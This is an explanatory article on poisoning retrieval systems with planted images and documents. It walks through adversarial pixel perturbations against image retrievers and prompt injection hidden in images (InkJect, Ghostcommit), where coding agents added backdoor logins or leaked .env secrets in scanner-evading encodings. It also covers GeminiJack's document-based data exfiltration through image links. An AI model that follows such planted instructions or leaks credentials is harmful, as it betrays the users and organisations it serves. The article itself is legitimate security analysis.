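# How attackers could plant images in knowledge bases, web indexes and shared drives

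## How images enter retrieval systems and what a planted image must do

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches items relevant to a question from a store of reference material and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer from them. The store, called the corpus, can hold text, photographs, diagrams and scanned pages. An organisation can keep an assistant's answers current by updating the corpus, without retraining the model, but anyone who can add to the corpus has some chance of changing the answers.

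A planted image is one that an attacker has got into the corpus. To do this, the attacker needs write access, meaning the ability to add or change items that the system will later index, either directly or through a public source such as an online encyclopedia. Research on the problem began with text. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) set out two conditions for a malicious passage: the system must retrieve it, and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, applied both conditions to collections of page images. Research has focused more on attacking the corpus than on protecting it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, catalogued 64 papers mainly about attacks, and 42 of those attacks act on the corpus before retrieval. Only 4 of the survey's 56 defence papers cover defences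 at that stage.

### A folder of scanned manuals

Suppose a heating company scans its equipment manuals into a shared folder and gives its technicians an assistant that answers questions using the manuals. A technician asks at what pressure the relief valve on a certain boiler should open.

In the standard sequence, which *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) lays out in eight steps, the system first converts every manual page into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that related items lie close together, and stores the embeddings in a database. It converts the technician's question in the same way, compares the question's embedding with each page's, and selects the top-k, meaning the k highest-ranked pages. It then adds those pages to the question and sends both to the model, which writes "3 bar", or whatever figure the page shows.

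k can be as small as 1. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of planted photographs, passed only the best match to the model, so each answer depended on one picture. Many systems also add a reranker, a slower model that compares the question with each candidate more closely and reorders the list before the final selection.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true, and the technician may never open the folder. The comparison measures relevance, and a forged page about the right valve on the right boiler is highly relevant.

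### How systems index images

The oldest approach to scanned pages is to extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR) and index only that text, as *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026) describes. This loses drawings and layout. Systems that search the images themselves use one of three methods.

In caption-based retrieval, a model writes a description of every image and the system searches the descriptions. Liang and colleagues give the score of an image $I$ for a question $q$ as

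$$S_{\text{caption}}(q, I) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),\, E_t(c)\big)$$

where $c$ is the caption, $E_t$ is the encoder that turns text into an embedding, and sim is a similarity function. The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which comes close to 1 when they point the same way.

The captioning model runs before anyone has asked a question, so it tends to describe whatever stands out. For the boiler page, it might produce "cutaway drawing of a boiler with relief valve and gauge" and omit the printed pressure. A detail missing from the caption does not affect the ranking, but the answering model can still use it to answer the technician's question if it receives the picture. Some systems pass the answering model the picture, some the caption and some both, and that choice determines which falsehoods can reach the answer.

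Shared-embedding retrieval does without the caption. It compares the question's embedding directly with the image's:

$$S_{\text{shared}}(q, I) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),\, E_v(I)\big)$$

Here $E_v$ is an image encoder. Developers train it together with the text encoder so that a picture and a sentence describing it receive similar numbers. Microsoft offers its search customers both methods, documented as "image verbalization" and "multimodal embeddings".

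The remaining method treats each page of a document as one picture, with its text, tables and drawings together. According to *EVIE* (2026), a paper on page retrieval, encoding pages directly keeps information that text extraction may lose. The simplest version stores one embedding per page and uses the shared-embedding formula, with the page as $I$. A single embedding often fails to capture the fine detail of a crowded page, so other versions store one for each small patch of it. In *Towards High-Performance Multimodal Discovery* (2026), which applies this to textbook pages, the system finds the most similar patch on the page for each piece of the question, then combines those best matches into one score. A manual page can therefore rank high for a question about relief valves because one corner of it shows one.

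An attacker's success depends heavily on the retriever. Shereen and colleagues tried to make one image that would rank first for every question put to a collection of 1,000 pages. They succeeded against CLIP, an older shared-embedding model, but against ColPali and GME, two newer models suited to document pages, the image never ranked first for any test question. They link this difference to a known weakness of CLIP, which places texts and images in separate regions of its embedding space. In the newer models, texts and images largely overlap. ColPali's patch-by-patch scoring also explains part of its resistance.

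### From file to answer

A planted image has to pass four stages. Someone writes it to a source on which the system draws. It survives ingestion, which covers everything a system does to a file between receiving it and making it searchable. The retriever returns it among the top-k for a question the attacker cares about. Finally, the answer follows it. Each stage presupposes the one before, so the chance of success from start to finish is a product of conditional probabilities:

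$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{ingested} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{ingested}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is about 0.25. An experimenter who tested only the last stage would report a 70 percent success rate for the same attack.

Researchers define the end-to-end success rate more narrowly than this product, as the share of target questions for which the system retrieves the planted item and the answer follows it. This corresponds to the last two factors. Liang and colleagues, for example, inserted each image directly into the test collection, so writing and ingestion could not fail. They also counted only images that had passed their own quality check, about 73 percent of those they attempted. Both choices are reasonable in a laboratory, but they leave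 out obstacles that a real attacker would face.

It matters that the probabilities are conditional, because altering an item can change whether it is retrieved. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on written product listings, in which a seller adds text meant to push a product to the top of an assistant's recommendations. Earlier tests had given the altered listing directly to the model. Yin and colleagues put it back into the catalogue, re-indexed everything and ran the search again. Listings with a blunt command to the model had been among the strongest attacks in the earlier tests, but only 59 percent of them reached the top ten search results, because the command diluted the listing's match to the shopper's question. Multiplying the clean listing's retrieval rate by the altered listing's success rate would have hidden this loss.

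For false pictures, multiplying the retrieval rate by the rate at which the model gives the attacker's answer comes closer to the measured end-to-end rate. On a collection of 30,000 photographs, the planted image ranked first for 79.8 percent of questions with the best captioning model that Liang and colleagues tried. One answering model gave the attacker's answer for 69.5 percent of planted images when shown them directly. The product is 55.5 percent, and the highest end-to-end rate they measured for that answering model with caption-based retrieval on the same collection was 55.9 percent.

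Ingestion gets the least attention of the four stages. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of research on text in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, noting that most experiments index whole documents, while working systems first split them into chunks. They measured how much of a malicious document's similarity to the target question remained in its best chunk. For three published attacks, the median at the smallest chunk size was about a third. An attack they designed to withstand splitting kept 81 percent, so chunking hinders only attackers who don't plan for it.

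Retrieval systems may shrink images, recompress them, run OCR over them or skip them. In a forum post, *Issues with Multimodal RAG in Azure AI Search*, a developer, Rana (2025), described a set-up that indexed pictures inside PDF files but ignored picture files uploaded on their own. This is one user's report and may reflect a configuration error, but either way, that system would have ignored a standalone picture uploaded by an attacker.

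### Instructions, false evidence and altered pixels

Planted images work in three different ways, and each way tends to fail at a different stage.

Some planted images carry readable instructions, such as a line on a manual page telling the model what to answer. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are placed in content that a model will read so that it follows the instructions of the content's author instead of its user's. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with introducing the idea for content that a model retrieves or receives, and later researchers with moving the instructions into images. The paper also notes that the filters operators use against injection check text but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

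The answer stage is usually the hardest for instructions in page images. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prepared text and page-image versions of 191 sources and gave both to six models. When planted instructions asked for an extra line or a changed format, every model followed them less often from the page image than from the text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly transcribed more than 90 percent of these instructions from the images but carried out far fewer, so poor legibility does not explain the difference.

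Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, was a bad exception. It replaced its whole answer with the attacker's phrase in 78 percent of page-image trials. The conditions favored the defender in some respects, since the system prompt told each model to treat the source as untrusted. The trials also didn't test retrieval, because the page was already in the model's context when each one began.

OCR weakens the protection that page images give. When Liu and colleagues replaced the images with OCR transcripts of the same pages, Qwen followed 42 percent of the extra-line and format instructions, compared with 1 percent from the images. A company that converts its scanned manuals to text at ingestion therefore makes its model more likely to follow planted instructions once they are retrieved. The retrieval loss that Yin and colleagues measured would presumably still apply.

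Other planted images contain no instruction and instead show false evidence. In the manuals folder, this would be a copy of the boiler page with a different pressure printed on it. Liang and colleagues studied the same attack with photographs. They took a real picture relevant to a question and had an image-editing model change the detail that determined the answer. Most of the picture stayed the same, so its embedding barely changed, and captions often left out the altered detail. The answering model then used the picture as the system intended. Across six models, the model followed the false picture in about 62 percent of the cases where it had answered correctly without any picture.

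In a well-stocked corpus, retrieval is probably the hardest stage for false evidence to pass. For every captioning model and image retriever that Liang and colleagues tested, the planted image ranked first less often as the collection grew from 1,000 to 30,000 images. The collections, COCO and Flickr30k, contain everyday photographs, so an edited picture of a particular bird competed mostly with unrelated scenes. A forged manual page has to compete with the genuine page it imitates. If k is larger than 1, the model may receive both, and these experiments don't show which it would rely on. Liang and colleagues found that passing three images instead of one lowered the attack's success by about 7 percentage points, but the two extra images were just the next-best matches from a photograph collection.

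In the third approach, the attacker starts with an ordinary page and makes small changes to its pixels, guided by a model's own calculations, until the retriever ranks the page highly and the answering model produces the chosen output. Shereen and colleagues limited the change to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and the altered page looked almost the same as the original. The page does not have to be related to the question, and their starting image was not relevant to any question in the test set.

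Such an image depends on the model the attacker used to compute it. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the internals of the victim's models and black-box if not. In the white-box setting, Shereen and colleagues made one page rank first for a single chosen question with all three retrievers they tried. In the black-box setting, they saw no transfer from one model to another. Computing the changes against several models at once helped only when the victim used one of those models. It helped particularly at the answer stage, and retrieval remained harder. The main obstacle is therefore retrieval by an unknown embedding model. Anyone can download many capable embedding models, which makes this obstacle smaller because the victim may use one of them. Resizing or recompressing the image at ingestion could also disturb such fine changes.

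### Image links that carry data out

Reports of security incidents involving AI assistants often mention images as a way to send stolen data to an attacker, which is easy to confuse with planting images for retrieval. In these incidents, the attacker's instructions, usually plain text in an email or document, cause the assistant to include an image link in its reply. The link points to the attacker's server and contains private data in its address. When the user's device tries to load the image, the request sends the data to that server. No model has to process an image, and the link may not lead to one.

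A planted image adds content to the corpus to change an answer, whereas an image link of this sort sends information out. The survey by Xu and colleagues similarly distinguishes attacks on integrity, which make a system produce or act on content the attacker chose, from attacks on confidentiality, which extract protected knowledge. An incident of data theft through an image link shows that an assistant obeyed text from outside and that its chat window loaded an outside address, but not that anyone has poisoned an image index. One attack can combine the two, since readable instructions in a planted image might lead a model to write such a link, and *Walking the Embedding Space* treats images that carry instructions as a way to extract a stored collection.

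### What the attacker controls

Routes into a corpus differ in how much they let an attacker decide, and four measures of control make them comparable.

An attacker has full control of an image's pixels if the system stores the file as supplied, partial control if a platform crops, re-encodes or stamps the image on the way in, and no control if the attacker can only choose among existing pictures. Computed pixel changes need nearly full control. A false figure on a manual page should survive a lot of processing, as long as it stays legible.

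Control of accompanying text covers titles, captions, file names and the words around an image on a page. Shereen and colleagues observe that when a corpus stores images paired with text, an attacker can put the expected question in the text and let the retriever match it. Liang and colleagues assumed the attacker had no control over text. The value of this control depends on the system. For example, a supplied caption helps the attacker a lot if the system indexes it, but not at all if the system ignores it and writes its own.

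A planted image's effect depends partly on when it enters the index and how long it stays there. Xu and colleagues stress that poison in a corpus can persist across questions and sessions, unlike a trick typed into a single chat. A moderator may delete a picture from a website while the assistant's index keeps its copy until the next rebuild. An image that is on the site for only an hour matters only if the system collects the page during that hour.

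The last measure is whose questions the image can affect. A picture uploaded to a private chat may affect only the uploader's own answers, while a page in the manuals folder affects every technician's. It also matters whether the attacker knows the questions beforehand. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on a fixed, known set of questions from attacks on a whole family of future ones, and they count 31 of the 64 attack papers in the second group, against 2 of the 56 defence papers. This distinction affects the injection budget, the number of items the attacker is assumed to plant, which is stated per target question or in total. Liang and colleagues used one image per known question, while the universal attack by Shereen and colleagues used one image in total. Both budgets are "one", but the universal attack is much more demanding because the same image has to work for all questions.

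An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their control over it. Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the models' internals and their knowledge of the training data or stored documents. They use "insider" only for someone with access to the internals. A technician who can save files to the manuals folder may know every page in it but nothing about the embedding model. Under their scheme, that technician is an "aware observer", even after years at the company.

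## Files uploaded by users and outside contributors

If a company indexes closed support tickets so that its assistant can draw on them later, a customer could attach a doctored screenshot to a ticket and influence the answers that other people get. The same screenshot could affect only one conversation if the customer attached it to a private chat with the assistant.

The risk from an upload depends mostly on where the file ends up. A file that the product keeps in the uploader's own session reaches nobody else. Support tickets, public code repositories, clinical archives and workplace folders pool files by design, though most of the people who add files to workplace folders are colleagues. A file can also become shared long after it was uploaded. A company that starts indexing its old tickets for an assistant takes in every attachment that customers have ever sent, and the people who handled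 those attachments at the time weren't considering that an assistant might read them.

Private sessions don't protect a user who uploads an attacker's image. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits extracted user data from Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, using images that looked harmless to the person uploading them. Each image contained instructions that became legible only after the system shrank the image. Such an image harms one person in one session, and the attacker has to reach each victim separately.

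### Images in code repositories

A code repository holds a project's source files, documentation, diagrams and logos. On public platforms such as GitHub, anyone with an account can propose a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then merges or rejects. In *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip*, dparkmit used Claude to count roughly 143,000 pull requests from people outside the project teams over the histories of eighteen major open-source AI projects.

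Coding agents now read these files too. Willison (2026) describes a coding agent as software that acts as a harness for a language model, adding prompts and tools. The agent uses the repository as a corpus, but it can search for files and open them without ranking embeddings. An attacker's image therefore doesn't need an embedding similar to the query if something else leads the agent to it.

The security company DeepKeep (2026) demonstrated an attack of this kind, called InkJect. The attacker hides instructions in an image in a public repository. When a developer asks a model to build a feature and refers it to that repository, the model opens the image. DeepKeep's announcement describes one test, in which the developer wanted a basic information page for a website. The model also added a member login system with administrator credentials, which would give the attacker full access to the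 site's back end, and the developer saw no sign of it. DeepKeep lists four susceptible models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. It disclosed the problem to both companies.

Anyone can create a public repository and add files to it, so an attacker may not need write access to someone else's project. The harder part may be getting a developer to use the repository.

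DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and its announcement contains few measurements. The company says success rates varied between models but gives none of them, and it doesn't identify the coding tool in which the models ran. IT-Online repeated the announcement almost word for word, and no independent team appears to have reproduced the result. The claim to novelty is also weak, because Trail of Bits had published its image attack ten months before, though DeepKeep describes earlier academic work on the subject as little more than a single paper.

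DeepKeep's chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, claims that models which would refuse a text-based attack obeyed when the instruction was in an image. Liu and colleagues found the reverse for minor instructions in page images, such as a change of format. Both findings could be right. Liu and colleagues told their models to distrust the source, whereas a developer who refers an agent to a repository is more or less vouching for it. Filters around a model might also block a written instruction but let an image through. Without DeepKeep's success rates, it is hard to conclude more.

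Ten days after DeepKeep's announcement, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed an attack that does write to someone else's project. They named it Ghostcommit and titled their disclosure *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.* According to *AI Security Incident Case*, an account by the security company NSFOCUS, the attacker opens a pull request that adds an image and a file named AGENTS.md, which projects use to give AI agents coding conventions. The text file refers agents to the image, and only the image contains the harmful instructions. Human reviewers see a binary file in the list of changes and usually don't open it. AI review tools such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip images by default.

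After the maintainer merges the change, the attack has no effect until a developer asks a coding agent for a routine module. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the image and follows the instructions in it, copying the contents of the project's .env file into the new code in an encoded form that secret scanners don't recognise. A .env file holds credentials such as API keys, database connection strings and cloud tokens. Once the developer publishes the code, the attacker can read the credentials.

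Retrieval is hardly an obstacle here, because AGENTS.md directs the agent to the image whatever the developer has asked for. But the attacker has to get the maintainer to accept a readable text file as well as the image, and the maintainer may open the image to find out why a list of coding conventions depends on it.

Chattopadhyay and Ediga examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 of the most active public repositories over 90 days. NSFOCUS reports that 73 percent of the merged ones reached the main branch without substantive review by a person or a bot. That figure, as NSFOCUS gives it, doesn't separate outsiders from project members, and the rate for outsiders' pull requests that contain images could be much lower. Ash, in *What I learned analyzing 800K GitHub pull requests*, found that 71 percent of code across GitHub went in with no second reader because its author also merged it. An outsider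 needs someone with merge rights to accept the change, and that person may have read it carefully without leaving a comment.

### Why the coding tool matters

Whether the merged image caused a leak depended heavily on the coding tool. In *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), Malwarebytes reports that Claude Sonnet, running in Cursor and Antigravity, read the PNG, followed the convention and wrote the secrets into the source code. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Sonnet read the same convention but refused, explaining that it would be inappropriate to exfiltrate secrets. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried, while Cursor and Antigravity leaked secrets with several.

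A harness determines which files the model reads, which conventions it follows and what guardrails apply. Any of these could explain the difference, and neither Malwarebytes nor NSFOCUS identifies which one did. Claude Code may give the model firmer instructions about credentials, or give less weight to a project's conventions. Testing each factor separately would show which ones matter.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) supports the general point with evidence from ordinary programming work. The developers of the Yuj harness ran the same model on the same tasks under two configurations of their tool and found that the configuration changed what the model accomplished. They were testing their own product, and on repairs instead of attacks, but the result makes it less surprising that one model could leak secrets in Cursor and protect them in Claude Code.

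Baran, the editor of Cyber Security News, notes that the proof of concept, including the pull request, is open source, so other researchers can repeat the test. They may get different results because vendors can change a harness at any time.

Claude Code's refusals also don't extend to every Anthropic product. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes text attacks by Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University on three agents that run on GitHub. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, disclosed an API key and an access token after Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 on CVSS, the standard ten-point scale for vulnerabilities. Opening the pull request was enough to start the agent, so Guan didn't need a maintainer to merge anything.

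An outsider can put content in front of some agents before any human has accepted it. A review tool that ignores images can't obey instructions in them, but it also lets them through to coding agents that will open them later. If vendors respond to Ghostcommit by making their review tools open images, those tools will be exposed to the same instructions.

### A poisoned medical archive

An attacker who wants an assistant to misread X-rays has no convention file to direct the model to a planted image. The image has to be retrieved for its similarity to the query, and the false answer has to override the model's considerable medical knowledge. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) tests M³Att, an attack designed for these conditions.

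In the systems they studied, the question includes a picture. A clinician submits a chest X-ray $Q$, the retriever finds the most similar X-rays in the archive, and the model receives those images together with the reports attached to them. The score of an archive image $I$ is

$$S_{\text{image}}(Q, I) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E_v(Q),\, E_v(I)\big)$$

where $E_v$ is the image encoder, as before. The report plays no part in the ranking. The attacker can therefore use the picture to get a record retrieved and the report to carry the falsehood.

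Chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings crowd together, and any submitted image has many genuine neighbours that would outrank a planted one. The attacker doesn't know which images clinicians will submit. But the crowding also helps, because X-rays gather around a limited number of typical views and disease patterns. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker a sample of the archive, sorted it into 40 clusters, and averaged the embeddings of the 50 images nearest each cluster's centre. Each average, $\mu_c$, stands in for the questions that clinicians might later ask. For each cluster they took a real image $x_0$ and looked for an altered version $x$ that solves

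$$\max_x \; \cos\big(E_v(x),\, \mu_c\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{16}{255}$$

The constraint limits the change to any pixel to 16 brightness steps, twice what Shereen and colleagues allowed for page images. The attacker could inject 40 records in total, which was less than 1 percent of the archive in every setting, so each archive held more than 4,000 records. In a case study, a planted image reached the top five for 0.01 percent of questions without the alterations and 5 percent with them.

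Yang and colleagues assume the attacker has considerable knowledge, though they call it limited. The attacker has a sample of 2,000 images, with 50 in each of 40 clusters. The researchers suggest the attacker could obtain the sample by interacting with the system, but extracting 2,000 patient images from a hospital's assistant would already be a serious breach. Public X-ray collections might work instead.

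They also report that the attack retrieved about as well in the black-box setting as in the white-box one. Their black-box attacker can't see inside the encoder but can still measure how each trial change affects an image's similarity to the target. At 500 steps per image and at least two measurements per step, 40 images would take at least 40,000 measurements. A hospital assistant that returns only written answers wouldn't provide these similarity measurements, so the attacker would have to compute the changes on a public encoder such as CLIP and hope that the hospital used the same one.

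Yang and colleagues argue that models with extensive medical training tend to reject or correct an obvious factual error in a retrieved report. They therefore had GPT-5 create false reports by changing genuine ones on points where the evidence leaves room for doubt. Some rewrites made a finding more or less severe. Others replaced the diagnosis with one that looks similar on the image and is about as likely, such as pulmonary edema in place of viral pneumonia, or changed the recommendation, for instance from an immediate scan to a follow-up in six months.

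The evidence that subtlety helps is indirect, because the component test for M³Att compares the rewritten reports with the original ones, not with crudely false ones. Another test compares M³Att with LIAR, an older text attack from outside medicine. GPT-4o scored 61.5 under M³Att and 71.1 under LIAR on yes/no questions about one X-ray collection when the system had retrieved a planted record.

The tests covered five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and the medical model LLaVA-Med) and five datasets. IU-XRay and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays with reports, while CRC100k, MHIST and PCam contain small tissue images for classification. Each model received only the best match. On average, the attack lowered performance by 8.78 percent compared with a clean archive.

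GPT-4o's results with the CLIP retriever vary widely around that average. The scores below put random guessing at 0 and perfect accuracy at 100.

| Dataset and task | No archive | Clean archive | Poisoned archive | Only questions that retrieved a planted record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-XRay, yes/no | 67.4 | 89.6 | 77.9 | 61.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR, yes/no | 24.0 | 37.8 | 36.8 | 14.0 |
| CRC100k, classification | 46.7 | 93.3 | 78.4 | 0.0 |
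| MHIST, classification | 12.1 | 70.2 | 39.6 | 14.3 |
| PCam, classification | 0.0 | 66.6 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The scale makes some of the losses look larger than they are. On the IU-XRay questions, the fall from 89.6 to 77.9 corresponds to a drop in ordinary accuracy from about 95 percent to about 89. The clean scores are also averages over several retrievers, so small differences mean little. Gemini 2.5 scored 3.1 on MHIST with a clean archive and 21.9 with a poisoned one, which suggests that it was close to guessing even before the poisoning.

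When the system retrieved a planted record, GPT-4o did much worse, and on three of the five datasets it did worse than with no archive. Some of those questions may have been harder to begin with, but the gap is large enough that the archive's main protection seems to be that retrieval can miss planted records. That protection weakens as planted records accumulate, and when they made up 8 percent of the archive, the attack got them retrieved almost every time.

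### Who can write to a clinical archive

The attacker has to add an altered image and a rewritten report together. When Yang and colleagues left out either the pixel changes or the false text, the models recovered much of their performance. Yang and colleagues don't explain how an attacker would get the access needed to add these records. In their experiments, they inserted the records directly into archives built from research datasets.

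In an ordinary hospital, images arrive from scanners on the internal network, and a radiologist reads them and signs a report. Patients can bring in images from elsewhere, but they don't write the hospital's reports. A false report would therefore have to come from staff with editing rights, contractors who maintain the system, or an intruder who has taken over one of their accounts. A false report in the live archive would also be in a patient's record, where a treating doctor might notice that it didn't fit.

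An assistant may well search a copy of the archive that contains only selected cases, with names removed. Whoever prepares that copy could add 40 records without touching any patient's chart, so no treating doctor would come across them. If the hospital fills the collection from public datasets, a tampered download would have the same effect.

Yang and colleagues tried filters that remove records with unusual or repetitive images, unusual or repetitive text, or a poor match between the two, but the attack's retrieval success barely changed. None of these filters checks where a record came from. If a hospital compared each report in the assistant's collection with the signed original, it would find the rewritten reports, however plausible, and the planted records that had no original.

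### Control, accounts and review

An uploader usually controls every pixel. A Git repository, for example, stores an image exactly as the contributor supplied it, although later resizing or OCR may disturb it. The uploader often controls the surrounding text too, such as the AGENTS.md file in a pull request or the customer's description in a support ticket. A contributor can choose when to submit an image but not when a maintainer will merge it. Once merged, the image stays until someone removes it, and it can affect anyone whose agent works on the project.

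Accounts make uploads traceable, which deters attackers more on some systems than on others. Git lets users enter any author name and email address, and few projects sign their changes consistently enough for the history to prove who wrote what. GitHub separately records which account opened a pull request, but creating a new account is free. After an attack, a maintainer who finds one bad image can still use that record to check everything else the account submitted. In a hospital, an account normally belongs to a named employee who could lose their job over a malicious upload, but that doesn't deter an intruder who has stolen the account.

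Support tickets are probably the easiest upload route for an attacker. Customers have to be able to open them and may need only an email address to do so. The employee who closes a ticket checks that the customer's problem is solved, but doesn't check whether the screenshot is fit to answer someone else's question.

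## Documents placed in shared drives

Companies keep much of what their staff need to know in shared drives, as the heating company does with its manuals. An assistant reads the drive through a connector, a program that signs in and passes files to the search system. A planted file can influence an answer only if the connector can access it and the system treats the person asking as allowed to read it.

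### How a connector reads a drive

Many connectors crawl the drive and keep a copy of what they find. *Google Drive external content connector*, documentation from the business software company ServiceNow, describes a typical one. The connector fetches files and attachments, along with their permissions, from eligible shared drives on a schedule or on demand. It stores the content and metadata as searchable records.

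Administrators decide which files a connector can read. Oracle's *Google Drive Data Source* describes two kinds of access. With standard access, the connector has its own service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, and reads only files that someone has shared with that account. With domain-wide delegation, it can impersonate users throughout the company's Google Workspace, Google's suite of office services. Administrators can also exclude folders and file types, so a company could keep standalone PNG files out of its index. A picture inside a PDF would still get in with the PDF.

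Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, retrieves information directly from Drive instead of from a copy, according to Google Cloud's *Set up a Google Drive data store*. An edit to a file could therefore affect answers much sooner than with Oracle's connector, which crawls files at an interval administrators set in days.

Most drives contain files that only some employees may read, such as salary lists, so the search system has to identify the user. Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources* describes how Google uses a company's identity provider, the service employees sign in through, to identify the searcher and check which documents that person can open. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers similar filtering for Drive files, copying Drive's access lists at each crawl and verifying the user's permissions again when they ask a question. The filtering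 is optional, and AWS warns customers not to rely on it alone unless another system has already authenticated the user.

If $\mathcal{K}$ is everything the connector can read and $\mathcal{K}_u$ is the part that user $u$ may open, a filtered search for question $q$ returns

$$\mathcal{R}(q, u) = \underset{I \in \mathcal{K}_u}{\text{top-}k}\; S(q, I)$$

where $S$ is the similarity score. Without filtering, $\mathcal{K}_u = \mathcal{K}$ for everyone.

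Permission filtering keeps the salary list from curious colleagues, but it does little against a planted file, because the owner of a file in Drive normally chooses who can read it. An attacker who wants to influence the finance team's answers shares a document with that team, and the filter correctly lets it through. The attack then affects only the people the attacker chose. Filtering can also make the planted file more likely to be retrieved, because it reduces the number of other files in the search. If a new employee can open 500 of a company's 50,000 files, that employee's searches rank the planted file against at most 499 others.

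### An employee, a partner and a stranger

An employee can usually save new files to the team's folders and often edit the existing ones. With edit access, the employee can replace the genuine boiler page instead of adding a forgery that has to outrank it. An employee also knows what colleagues ask and how they phrase it.

An invited partner, such as a contractor or supplier, has the same powers inside any folder the company shares with them. If the boiler manufacturer saves its manuals in the folder, the heating company has little reason to check the figures, and probably nothing to check them against. The partner's reach depends on who else can open the folder and whether the connector covers it.

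A stranger who can't write to a company's folders can still create a document in their own Drive and share it with an employee. Whether the assistant can then find it depends on the connector. ServiceNow's connector reads shared drives, so it should miss the document until someone copies it into one. With Oracle's standard access, the stranger would have to share the document with the service account, whose address few outsiders would know. Delegated access is riskier because a connector that acts as an employee may see whatever other people have shared with that employee. A company can block sharing from outside accounts, but this also makes it harder for partners to share files.

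### GeminiJack

In 2025, researchers at Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, found that a document in a workplace drive could make Gemini Enterprise leak company data. They called the attack GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes how it worked.

The company using Gemini Enterprise had chosen which data sources the assistant could search, and the assistant had access to them for every question. The attacker wrote and shared an ordinary-looking Google document containing hidden instructions. An email or a calendar invitation would also have worked.

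An employee triggered the attack by searching for something related to the document's subject. In Noma's example, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, the document concerned budgets and the employee asked to see the company's budgets. The employee didn't have to open the document or know it existed, since the attacker could share it without sending a notification. Getting the document retrieved was probably easier than the rest of the attack. Yin and colleagues found that blunt commands made product listings harder to retrieve, but a document has room to surround the command with ordinary text about budgets.

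Once Gemini had retrieved the document, it followed the hidden instructions and searched the company's Gmail, Calendar and Docs for sensitive material, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as a scan of "authorized Workspace data". Its reply contained the information the employee had asked for, along with an image link of the kind described earlier, which sent the stolen material to the attacker.

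Accounts differ on who could trigger the attack. Noma's example refers to "any employee", while SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes a document shared with the victim. If the permission filter was on, "any employee" can only mean anyone with access to the document. It is also unclear whether a complete stranger could have shared it. Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, refers to a "shared or externally contributed document" in TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution*, which certainly covers documents from partners and may cover those from strangers.

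Noma demonstrated the theft in a video, and none of the press accounts identifies a real victim. *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, still classifies the case as an incident, the monitor's label for cases where harm has occurred. The entry's explanatory notes are AI-generated and contradict each other. Several describe the theft as having happened, while the note on SC Media's article classifies the case as a hazard because Google fixed the flaw before it did any harm.

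Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described its findings accurately, and said it had mitigated the flaw. SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine say Noma reported the flaw to Google in June 2025, while SecurityWeek says May. Google acknowledged the report in August and resolved the problem by November, about five months after Noma reported it. Noma published its account on 8 December.

Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related search product, interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products, and Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows or retrieval-augmented generation. According to Noma's post, the fix addresses the underlying confusion between instructions and content, but Levi told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed how it works. Gemini Enterprise still has to read documents that other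 people wrote, and without those details outsiders can't tell whether a differently written document would succeed.

### What an image in the same document would need

Noma planted only text, and the only image involved was the one linked in Gemini's reply. The attack could have failed in more ways if the attacker had put the instructions in a picture inside the budget document.

The attack would work only if the system processed the picture. Shereen and colleagues note that most retrieval systems for PDF files either extract the main text and ignore images or run OCR on them. Ignoring the picture stops the attack, while running OCR turns the picture back into text, which makes the attack much like Noma's.

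A picture inside a document could be easier to retrieve than a picture on its own, because a search can match the document's text. But if the system indexes the picture separately from the text, the picture itself has to match the question.

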